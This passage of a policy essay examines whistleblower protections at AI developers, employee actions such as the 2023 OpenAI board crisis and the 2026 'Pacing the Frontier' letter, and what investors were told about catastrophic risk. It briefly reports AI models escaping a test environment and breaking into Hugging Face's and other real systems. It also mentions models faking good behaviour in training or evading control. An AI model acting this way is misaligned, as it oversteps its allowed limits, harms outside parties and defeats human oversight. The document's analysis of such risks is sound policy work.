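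Measure 8.3 in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says this involves, for example, periodically telling employees about the company's whistleblower protection policy and letting them challenge decisions internally. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that leaders should set the tone, and that staff should have incentives and enough independence to assess risks without bias. Another sign of such a culture, under the code, is that people use internal reporting channels and their reports get an appropriate response.

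This is a better test than whether a channel exists. A company could satisfy much of SB 53 with a web form that nobody trusts, but a company that follows the code should notice if nobody uses the form. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, though. Staff may be afraid, they may have nothing to report, or they may be raising problems with their managers and getting them fixed.

Article 4 of the AI Act also requires companies that provide or use AI systems to support their staff's AI literacy, but it does not require them to teach staff about catastrophic risk. The EU amended the article in July 2026. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the amended duty an "obligation of means", which means that a company must make an effort but need not achieve a particular result. The amended article, reproduced in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's guide *AI literacy*, states that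 companies need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy.

The act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. Those harms could in principle include human extinction, but the duty applies to any organisation that uses AI, and what it requires depends on the system and the setting. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications should teach its staff that the system can make mistakes or discriminate, but it has no reason to teach them how a model might fake good behaviour in training.

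A developer of advanced models has more reason to do so, because its engineers work with systems that could try to evade control. The Bundesnetzagentur advises organisations to consider the risks of the specific system in its context, which at such a company could well include sabotage by a model. But Article 4 doesn't mention that risk or require any particular course, test or certificate. An introductory session on how language models work and where they go wrong might satisfy it.

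Enforcement will also vary between countries. According to Crowell & Moring's *Employer AI Literacy Obligations Under the EU AI Act*, written before the amendment, national authorities enforce Article 4, and the act leaves any penalties to member states. Employees who want to report a breach of the AI Act have firmer support, because Article 87 extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who do so.

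### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In July 2026, PolicySoup's page on the bill still listed it there, with no hearings or other activity on record.

The bill would protect employees and independent contractors anywhere in the country. According to PolicySoup's summary, these workers could report AI security vulnerabilities or violations internally or to regulators, the Department of Justice or Congress.

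Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) concluded in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill does most of what a strong law should do, but found gaps that could exclude some of the best-placed witnesses, including evaluators whom a developer contracts to test its models and employees who report violations of state AI law. Those gaps are serious because the main American rules on catastrophic AI risk are state laws, and because developers increasingly rely on outside testers. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, an outside tester who found that a developer had lied about its safety framework could be left unprotected for both reasons.

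### What the companies promise

After the exit agreements became public, some companies offered employees more than the law requires. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. It bans retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to contact government agencies.

Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety framework, staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer's conduct went to the board. Anthropic also promised in the framework not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Some of its earlier agreements had included such terms, and in mid-2024 it told the people who had signed those agreements that they were free to speak about safety.

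Google's public code of conduct covers the whole company and was not written with AI catastrophes in mind. It tells employees to report misconduct and forbids retaliation.

OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of concerns than Anthropic's channel, which was about breaches of one document. Anthropic's promise goes further than OpenAI's policy in protecting public criticism, where American law offers the least protection. But promising not to restrict criticism does not commit a company to keep employing the critic, and companies can revise their own policies. SB 53 now sets a minimum for all large developers, but it does not require them to publish their reporting policies, so outsiders may not be able to compare the policies.

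### A withheld test result

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in San Francisco tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. One test suggests that a new model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A week before the release, she reads the summary prepared for the board and finds that it omits the result.

Her job makes her a covered employee. But SB 53 does not require companies to show test results to their directors, so the omission may be legal, and she has to connect it to something the law does cover. If the company's safety framework promises that the board will see such results, the company has violated both the framework and SB 53. If the company publishes a risk summary that leaves out the result, it may be misleading the public. She can also argue that the release itself creates a specific and substantial danger.

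An employee who reports a concern could be wrong. A colleague may have found a fault in the test she relied on, or the directors may have received the result separately. The law still protects her if her belief was reasonable, so she should keep a record of what she saw and whom she asked. Copying confidential files to a personal account is riskier, because the company could try to dismiss her for the copying instead.

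| Whom she tells | What protects her | Where the protection runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | SB 53, if she has reasonable cause | The manager may have removed the result |
| The anonymous channel | Her anonymity, and SB 53's duty to send her monthly updates | Few people know about the test, so colleagues may guess who reported it |
| A director | SB 53, if the director counts as a person with authority over her | The law does not mention directors as recipients |
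| The Attorney General or a federal authority | SB 53, if she has reasonable cause | The authority may not act before the release |
| The SEC | Rule 21F-17 and federal whistleblower law | She needs a possible breach of securities law, such as misleading investors |
| A journalist or the public | Nothing in SB 53 | The company may dismiss her or sue her for breach of confidence |

The engineer most wants to reach the directors, but the law gives her no certain way to do so before the release, which is a week away. A report through the anonymous channel only has to reach them within a quarter. Writing to a director directly is faster, but a court might have to decide whether a board member has "authority over" an engineer several levels below.

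Reporting to the Attorney General is a safer choice for an employee, and SB 53 does not require the employee to complain internally first. But the law gives the Attorney General no power to stop a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than Anthropic's revenue per employee over two months. A call from the Attorney General's office might still get the directors' attention.

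Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee's report to a supervisor. An employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, unless there is an imminent and serious danger to public health.

If the directors see the result and approve the release anyway, the company may not have violated SB 53, provided it followed its framework and described the risk honestly. The engineer can still report the danger to the Attorney General, but no official has to act on her report, and SB 53 does not protect her if she makes the danger public.

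## What informed employees have done

Employees acting together can do much more than the law lets any one of them do alone. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the board reinstated the chief executive it had dismissed five days earlier. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of competing AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development, and one signatory publicly resigned from Anthropic that September. Many of these people worked for companies whose leaders had warned of catastrophe, so their actions provide some evidence about whether such warnings influence employees.

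### The OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI. Investors and employees held stakes in a for-profit subsidiary but had no power over the directors. OpenAI had tried to prepare both groups for this. According to Fortune (2023), it asked investors and employees to sign the same commitment that the founding charter "always comes first". Karnofsky had recommended something similar earlier that year.

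On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at the research centre CSET. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" but gave almost no detail. They also removed his co-founder Greg Brockman from the board, and Brockman quit the company that day.

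Employees heard more from Altman's side than from the board. In a deposition shown to a jury in 2026, McCauley said the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Even the board's allies could not get an explanation. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had helped to document complaints about Altman, and the board had made her interim chief executive. Yet according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book on the affair, she and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the board explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes.

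On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI laboratory. The next day employees sent the directors a letter demanding that they resign. In it they pointed out that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, as Gulf News reported. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed the letter. Sutskever signed too, after apologising for his part in the dismissal. Staff had pressed him all weekend to change sides, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

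Investors also wanted Altman back. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI and wanted to keep its access to the models. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture capital funds had little leverage and no control, so they lobbied for his return and considered suing the board. According to Beltran (2023), they did this because OpenAI might become worthless with Altman at Microsoft. One fund, Thrive Capital, also had some influence over employees because it was leading an offer to buy their shares at an $86 billion valuation and had not yet sent the money.

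The directors held out at first. A person close to the negotiations told The Irish Times that the directors were ready to find out whether employees would really quit. They gave in on Tuesday night, and Altman returned as chief executive. Of the four directors, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Its new chairman, Bret Taylor, had been on a list of candidates that investors drew up. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he had to accept an investigation, which concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Thrive's purchase went ahead.

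The investors got what they wanted without a vote. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. So did an offer from the software company Salesforce, which promised to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to Fortune (2023). Thrive's offer gave employees something to lose if Altman did not return.

### Money or mission

A common reading of the crisis is that the staff chose money over the mission, and the timing supports it. Employees expected to sell shares within weeks at a valuation almost three times that April's, and Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" without Altman.

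Most of the OpenAI employees who threatened to move to Microsoft do not seem to have wanted the jobs there. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), which summarises reporting by Business Insider, describes staff who disliked Microsoft's culture and feared losing money by moving. Wccftech, drawing on the same reporting, adds that Microsoft's promise was only verbal and that one employee doubted it would replace lost equity. Employees who left could have lost the money they were trying to protect, so some signatories were probably bluffing, though the board gave in before anyone could find out how many.

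But employees could have signed for other reasons. Many admired Altman and credited him with the company's success. Some felt pressured to sign, according to Wccftech. In the end all but about 25 employees signed, and anyone who expected Altman to return had a reason to do so. Toner has since said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

At least one employee says she signed for the sake of safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI risk at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to a trial report reposted by SarkariForms. She was explaining a choice she had made more than two years earlier, and she was a witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Her explanation is still plausible, because someone who cared only about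 catastrophic risk could reasonably have preferred a flawed OpenAI to one absorbed into Microsoft.

The board also never asked its staff to give anything up for safety. Shear said the board had not removed Altman over any specific safety disagreement. Yet the directors may have had a complaint relevant to safety. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had claimed a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need review by the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. McCauley described lies and resistance to oversight. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal.

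Altman told the court "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury did not settle whether that was true, because it found that Musk had brought his claims too late. But if the directors had complained in November 2023 that a safety review was skipped, employees who understood why those reviews matter could have weighed the complaint.

One line in the staff letter does suggest that OpenAI's efforts to teach the charter had failed. Employees complained that the directors had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". This could be true under a charter that puts humanity first, but nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter that treated it as outrageous. Many of them had apparently agreed to the charter without accepting that following it might mean the end of the company. But even an employee committed to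 the charter would want to know what danger justified destroying the company.

The crisis is therefore weak evidence that informed employees will abandon a mission for money, but much better evidence that a prior commitment will not make people accept a costly, unexplained decision. The investors had signed the same commitment, and some were considering a lawsuit within days.

### The departures of 2024

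In 2024 OpenAI dissolved two long-term safety teams. The Superalignment team's task was to keep AI under human control, and Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, studied the risks of human-level AI. The company offered members of both teams other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and she left. About half her team also left.

These departures show that some people who understood the risk would rather leave than work on something else. After they left, OpenAI had fewer employees who could explain the risk to the rest. The company changed one decision that year by releasing former staff from the exit agreements that had kept them quiet. This helped anyone who wanted to warn the public, but it had no direct effect on which models OpenAI built.

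### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow too fast for people to understand or control. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing progress.

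The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it.

The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, and Willison noted that the count later reached 1,324. The launch-day list, which akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

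These numbers are large for a petition but small as a share of staff. By the evening of the launch, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to rough figures that thezvi reproduced, which use headcounts from LinkedIn. The last figure is probably too high, since it seems to include signatories from all of Google but only Google DeepMind's headcount. In 2023, by comparison, about 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter to their board.

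Signing the letter in 2026 carried little risk for most people. It made a request of the government rather than their employers, and it contained no threat to resign. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared some consequence or wanted privacy.

A signature also reveals little about what a person believes. Seventy signatories left comments, which range from alarm to mild caution. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. The organisers left extinction out of the text, which allowed people with all these views to sign. thezvi defended the omission as necessary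 to get so many prominent names. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" a level of danger that would get a bridge closed immediately.

Some of the comments suggest how people came to worry. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model) at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, said he no longer writes his own code. Walker Smith of Meta cited the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. Few people explain their views in a petition, but these three pointed to events and to their own work. This fits the finding from workplace safety that people learn more from practice than from lectures.

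The letter may also have shown employees that people at other companies wanted to slow down too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued that coordination becomes possible once people at every company can see this. An internal course cannot easily show it, because the course reaches only one company's staff.

### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

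Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that a former Anthropic employee gave up his equity by leaving after four months, because no shares vest until an employee has stayed for six. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners. California's whistleblower law would probably not have helped him much, since he was not alleging a violation and wanted to address the public.

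Coxon's comparison of his two employers is more relevant to employee education than his resignation is. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalised the civilisational stakes", while those at Anthropic understand the stakes well but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. He told WIRED that his Anthropic colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

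If he is right, a company can teach its staff about the risk well and still race its competitors. Employees who fear a catastrophe and trust their own company more than its rivals may work harder because of the fear. This is one man's impression after only four months at Anthropic, but it is a serious reason to doubt that education alone will make a company cautious.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best, but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* also quoted his caveat that the risk from present models is low and that he worries about future systems that improve themselves. Hubinger's "next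 decade" runs to about 2036, several years beyond the date in Coxon's post.

Coxon and Hubinger held similar views of the danger, but one resigned and the other stayed. An employee's worry therefore does not by itself determine what he will do. He also has to decide whether he can reduce the risk more from inside the company, which depends on how much he trusts its leaders and what his job allows him to change.

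Some people suspected a stunt, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argued that no bank arranging such a sale would want a senior researcher announcing that the company has no plan. Its simpler explanation was that if a company recruits people who take extinction seriously, they will sometimes act on it. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, was another such employee. He resigned in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril".

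### Whether the companies changed course

The endorsements of *Pacing the Frontier* committed OpenAI and Anthropic to very little, since the letter asked for government help with tools that did not exist yet. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI also deactivated one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in and restricted researchers' access to it, but it had announced this before the letter came out, when it disclosed the incident. The break-in probably caused both OpenAI's response and much of the support for the letter, so it is hard to credit the letter with any later caution.

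Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published a long essay calling on the industry to pace the frontier. Anthropic also promised in September to disclose more about how it uses AI to build AI. Wang and Soni noted in a Reuters report that the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days after the essay. The resignation may have influenced the essay or its timing, but Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so he did not need Coxon to persuade him. There is no public evidence that the letter, the resignation or Hubinger's reply delayed any model.

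Hubinger's reply could have affected the wording of Anthropic's prospectus. Before the filing, State of AI observed that if the company played down the risk, one of its senior researchers would be on record contradicting it. The prospectus did mention existential risk. A draft from before his reply, if one became public, would show whether the warning was already there.

### Selection and equity

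Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and others surely did too. Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. They may have learned more about the risk at work, or been more worried before they applied. Amodei's signature could also explain part of the gap.

The signatories then selected themselves from within each company. Someone who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, never received it, or thought, like Soares, that it was too weak. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that the roughly 96 per cent of employees who had not signed by that evening were unconcerned, or that the comments of 70 signatories represent the industry's views.

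Equity gave OpenAI employees a reason to bring Altman back in 2023, whatever they thought about safety. It can also delay resignations. Before Coxon, most of the researchers who left big AI companies over safety worries had stayed for years and cashed out their shares first, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. When an employee resigns just after her shares vest, outsiders cannot tell whether she had only just decided to leave or had been waiting for the shares.

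Coxon's departure is more informative because he did not wait. The sacrifice makes it more likely that he meant what he said, but not that his forecast is right. He still holds OpenAI shares from his previous job, which may have made the loss easier to bear.

Departures also distort survey results, because they remove the most worried people. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 employees are very worried about catastrophic risk. A course persuades ten more, and half of the 30 then resign. In a survey of the remaining 85, 15 people, or 18 per cent, would be very worried, so the course would seem to have made the staff slightly less concerned.

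### A survey of new staff

A company could separate the effects of selection and education by surveying recruits before their first day and again six months and a year later. If Anthropic's recruits were already much more worried than OpenAI's before they started, Anthropic's teaching would explain less of the difference between their staffs. A company would also have to survey the people who leave, or its survey would have the same flaw as the one in the example.

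The survey should ask people to explain how a model might evade control, as well as how worried they are. It should also ask whether they would support delaying a launch if the delay was expected to cut the value of their shares by a fifth, and record how many shares they hold and when those shares vest. Researchers could then check whether people who understand the danger become less willing to accept a delay as their stake grows.

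Even a before-and-after comparison could mislead. Someone who joined an AI company in June 2026 might well have been more worried by September without any training, because of the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's posts. To separate the effect of training from the effect of such events, the company could randomly choose half of its recruits to take a course in their first month, then compare the two halves before giving the course to the rest. With 300 people in each half, this comparison could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points, which Field's experiment was much too small to do.

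An outside organisation would need to run the survey so that it could link each person's answers over time without showing them to managers. Some recruits would still give the answer they thought their employer wanted, and others would answer honestly but be wrong about themselves. If a survey had asked OpenAI's staff in October 2023 whether the charter came before the company's survival, many might have said yes.

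## What private investors were told

People who invest in a private company learn about its risks mostly from documents the public never sees. The company pitches to a few chosen investors and answers their questions, and in a large funding round it may also give them a written list of risks. Lawyers then negotiate a contract that sets out what the investors will own and which decisions they cannot influence. OpenAI's investors signed the same commitment to its charter as its employees did, but some of them considered suing the board in November 2023.

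The contract can also make it hard to leave. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed a company through which OpenAI employees appear to have held their stakes. Members needed the company's consent to sell, so unlike shareholders in a listed company, they could not freely sell if they disliked a decision. The agreement also voided any sale that would force the company to file reports with the SEC. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or the company would cancel their entire stake.

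### OpenAI's warning

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced that its paperwork for investors and employees began with the main terms in "big purple boxes" (OpenAI, 2019). The commitment to the charter applied "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the non-profit's board at the time, advised AI companies four years later to do much the same.

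The operating agreement warned investors more starkly that they could lose their capital and see no return, and that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", as ProMarket quotes it. In August 2025, Mint reported that Business Insider had noticed another warning on OpenAI's website, that nobody could be sure what money would be for once AGI existed.

Most of this warning is about ordinary financial risk. Many start-ups fail, and OpenAI could reinvest all its profits without owing its investors anything. Only the line about money concerns AI itself, and it describes a world in which OpenAI has succeeded. Money might matter less because machines have made everything cheap or because the economy has collapsed, and the warning does not specify which. It does not mention mass deaths or loss of human control, so an investor could take all of it seriously and still think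 the worst possible outcome was losing her money.

OpenAI's 2019 announcement was more informative. It listed three risks: machines pursuing badly specified goals, malicious people subverting AI systems, and an economy that grows out of control without improving human lives. OpenAI also said it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that left too little time for safety. Investors who read this would have known why OpenAI wanted such unusual terms.

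OpenAI also capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected lower caps in later rounds. Any return above the cap would go to the non-profit. A speaker in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* called the hundredfold limit "almost infinite return". According to the article *Non-profit motives*, a rule change would have raised the cap by 20 per cent a year from 2025, so ten increases would have taken it past 600 times the investment.

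A cap that high matters only if the company makes enormous profits, so setting it also showed investors that OpenAI thought such profits were possible. The critics who regard AI warnings as advertising could reasonably cite the cap.

Investors put money into OpenAI despite the warning. By the time of Mint's report, OpenAI had finalised a $40 billion round at a $300 billion valuation, and its employees were planning to sell shares at a $500 billion valuation. The buyers may have dismissed the warning, or believed it and still thought the investment was worth the risk.

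### What the restructuring changed

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation whose owners all hold ordinary shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI had argued in May that capped profits made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

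Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the restructuring, compares the old and new terms. The table gives the points that matter most to investors.

| | Before October 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Capped, with any excess going to the non-profit | Uncapped |
| Conflicts between mission and profit | The mission came first | The mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security |
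| Choice of directors | Investors had no say | The Foundation appoints them, but a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of them in any twelve months |
| AGI technology | Excluded from Microsoft's rights | No longer excluded |

Investors gained in every row of the table, but OpenAI has not disclosed the later caps, so it is hard to tell how much they gained from the removal of the cap. CNBC put Microsoft's stake after the restructuring at $135 billion, which is roughly ten times what it had invested and far below the first round's limit.

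The new voting right is also hard to use. If votes are proportional to shares, removing a director without the Foundation's support would have required the holders of about nine-tenths of the other shares to vote together.

Investors still have to accept that OpenAI may hold back a product. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated this power and can act if the Foundation's directors neglect it, which makes it firmer than a notice to investors. But Not For Private Gain pointed out that some of the details are in documents the public cannot see, and that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Critics fear this gives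 the Foundation a financial reason to put speed ahead of the caution it is responsible for.

OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The notice on the cover of the Aestas agreement had put the mission of "safe artificial general intelligence" ahead of profit.

### The risk document of 2026

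Early in 2026 OpenAI gave prospective investors a document much closer to a prospectus. CNBC saw it and described its list of risks on 23 March. OpenAI warned that it depended on Microsoft for "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", and that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership. It estimated its commitments to buy computing power at about $665 billion through 2030, roughly fifty times its 2025 revenue. It also warned that a regional conflict affecting the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could cause "severe disruptions". Other risks included Elon Musk's lawsuits and OpenAI's structure as a public benefit corporation under a foundation.

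The closest thing to catastrophic risk in CNBC's account is a passage about at least 14 lawsuits in which ChatGPT users or their relatives blame the product for "mental illness leading to suicide, death or other injury". These allegations are about harm to individuals, and OpenAI listed them as legal cases it was reviewing.

CNBC did not mention any warning in the document about mass deaths, loss of control or superintelligence. The document most likely omitted these risks or treated them briefly. CNBC covered only part of a long list of risk factors and may have left out such a warning, but its reporter read closely enough to notice that the list didn't name Sam Altman, and would probably have mentioned a passage on human extinction.

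OpenAI had been much blunter in public. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published in November, called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, described this as one of the company's starkest warnings yet. According to Capacity, OpenAI also wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

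That second sentence should matter even to an investor who cares only about returns. If OpenAI builds a superintelligent system it cannot control, its own standard requires it to keep the system off the market, but it would still owe money for the computing power it had ordered. CNBC's account of the risk document covers the spending commitments but does not mention that this standard could keep OpenAI from earning the revenue to pay for them.

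OpenAI closed the round on 31 March with $122 billion in commitments, at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Amazon, the largest investor, negotiated its own terms. It promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). A long pause for safety could therefore delay money that OpenAI needs. The round was the first that OpenAI opened to smaller investors, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round* (2026) reported, and few of them could have negotiated terms as Amazon did.

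### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's investors also accepted limits on their power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, now elects most of the directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a lawsuit over lost profits would probably fail if the directors had properly considered shareholders' interests before putting the public first. Anyone who invested on these terms accepted that Anthropic might hold back a valuable model, but the terms do not specify what would lead it to do so.

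Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, gave investors more information. Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation directly caused by a model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

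Anthropic also promised to prepare for the cost: "We will manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training". Its partners would keep access to existing models during a pause, so it would still have some revenue. This was close to what Karnofsky had recommended seven months earlier. But the clause did not specify a cash reserve or how long a pause Anthropic should be able to afford, or require it to discuss the plan with investors. To keep the promise, the company would probably have needed computing contracts it could postpone and funding that did not depend on the next model, and a condition like Amazon's would have made the promise harder to keep.

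The commitment to pause lasted more than two years. In both the October 2024 and May 2025 versions, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the unconditional promise with narrower ones.

Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. In April 2026 it added that it may consider pausing in other cases. The current governance measures do not include the old promise about finances.

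Anthropic said it made the change because a company acting alone cannot keep the overall risk low. If it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, though every company in a close race can make it, and none would pause if they all did.

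The change also made it harder for investors to predict when Anthropic would stop. In 2023 that depended on the company's own models and safeguards. Now it also depends on how far its competitors trail it and how safe their models are. Anthropic can still pause without a binding promise, as it did in 2026, when it suspended some training after its models broke into real systems. But a suspension of a few weeks is much easier to afford than the open-ended pause it once promised to prepare for.

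Anthropic informed investors of the change, along with everyone else, by publishing the new policy. Its rules required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which had no veto over the policy, and required the company to make the changes public. They did not require separate notice to investors. Publication alone does not show whether Anthropic discussed the change with investors beforehand. Advance discussion would matter most to people who had invested because of the promise. Those interested only in returns would probably have welcomed the change, since it made a long and expensive pause less likely.

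The company now gives many employees more information about catastrophic risk than it promises to investors. Since July 2026, it has had to give at least 200 employees its unredacted Risk Reports, and the rest of its regular-clearance staff get a nearly complete version. In its governance measures, the company promises investors nothing beyond what the public can read.

### What a signature proves

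OpenAI probably did make its unusual structure "crystal clear" to investors, as ProMarket argues. But a contract also binds people who only skimmed it, so a signature is poor evidence that the signer understood even the terms.

The terms investors negotiated are better evidence. Before OpenAI restructured, investors in two of its funding rounds reportedly won the right to take back tens of billions of dollars if the company did not remove its non-profit controls by certain deadlines. These investors clearly understood that the non-profit could overrule them, and wanted to end that power. They may have thought that catastrophe was unlikely, or that the non-profit's board was a bad safeguard against it, or they may not have thought about catastrophe at all.

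Investors learn little about catastrophic risk from ownership terms, which cover who will make a decision and what an investor might lose by it. The terms do not explain how a model could fake good behaviour in testing, or why a company might withhold a model that seems to work perfectly. OpenAI's 2019 announcement did list some dangers, but not how likely they were.

A company could check whether its investors understand the risk by asking each large one, before signing, to describe a situation in which the company should withhold a finished model. An investor could answer "if it fails a safety test" just from understanding the contract, but explaining why a dangerous model might pass the test takes some understanding of the risk. The company could also ask how a six-month delay would affect the value of the investment, and whether the investor would still support the delay.

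Promises in the contract would be more convincing than good answers. Investors could agree to keep funding the company through a safety pause, or to extend any deadline that falls during one. Either term would show that they had considered a pause and accepted some of its cost. Amazon's condition shows that a large investor can write its priorities into a contract.

Even then, only the people negotiating the investment would learn from the list of risks. T. Rowe Price, which manages other people's savings, was among the firms that led OpenAI's 2026 funding round. Its fund managers could study the list before they invested, but the savers had no contract with OpenAI to read.

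## What securities law requires companies to disclose

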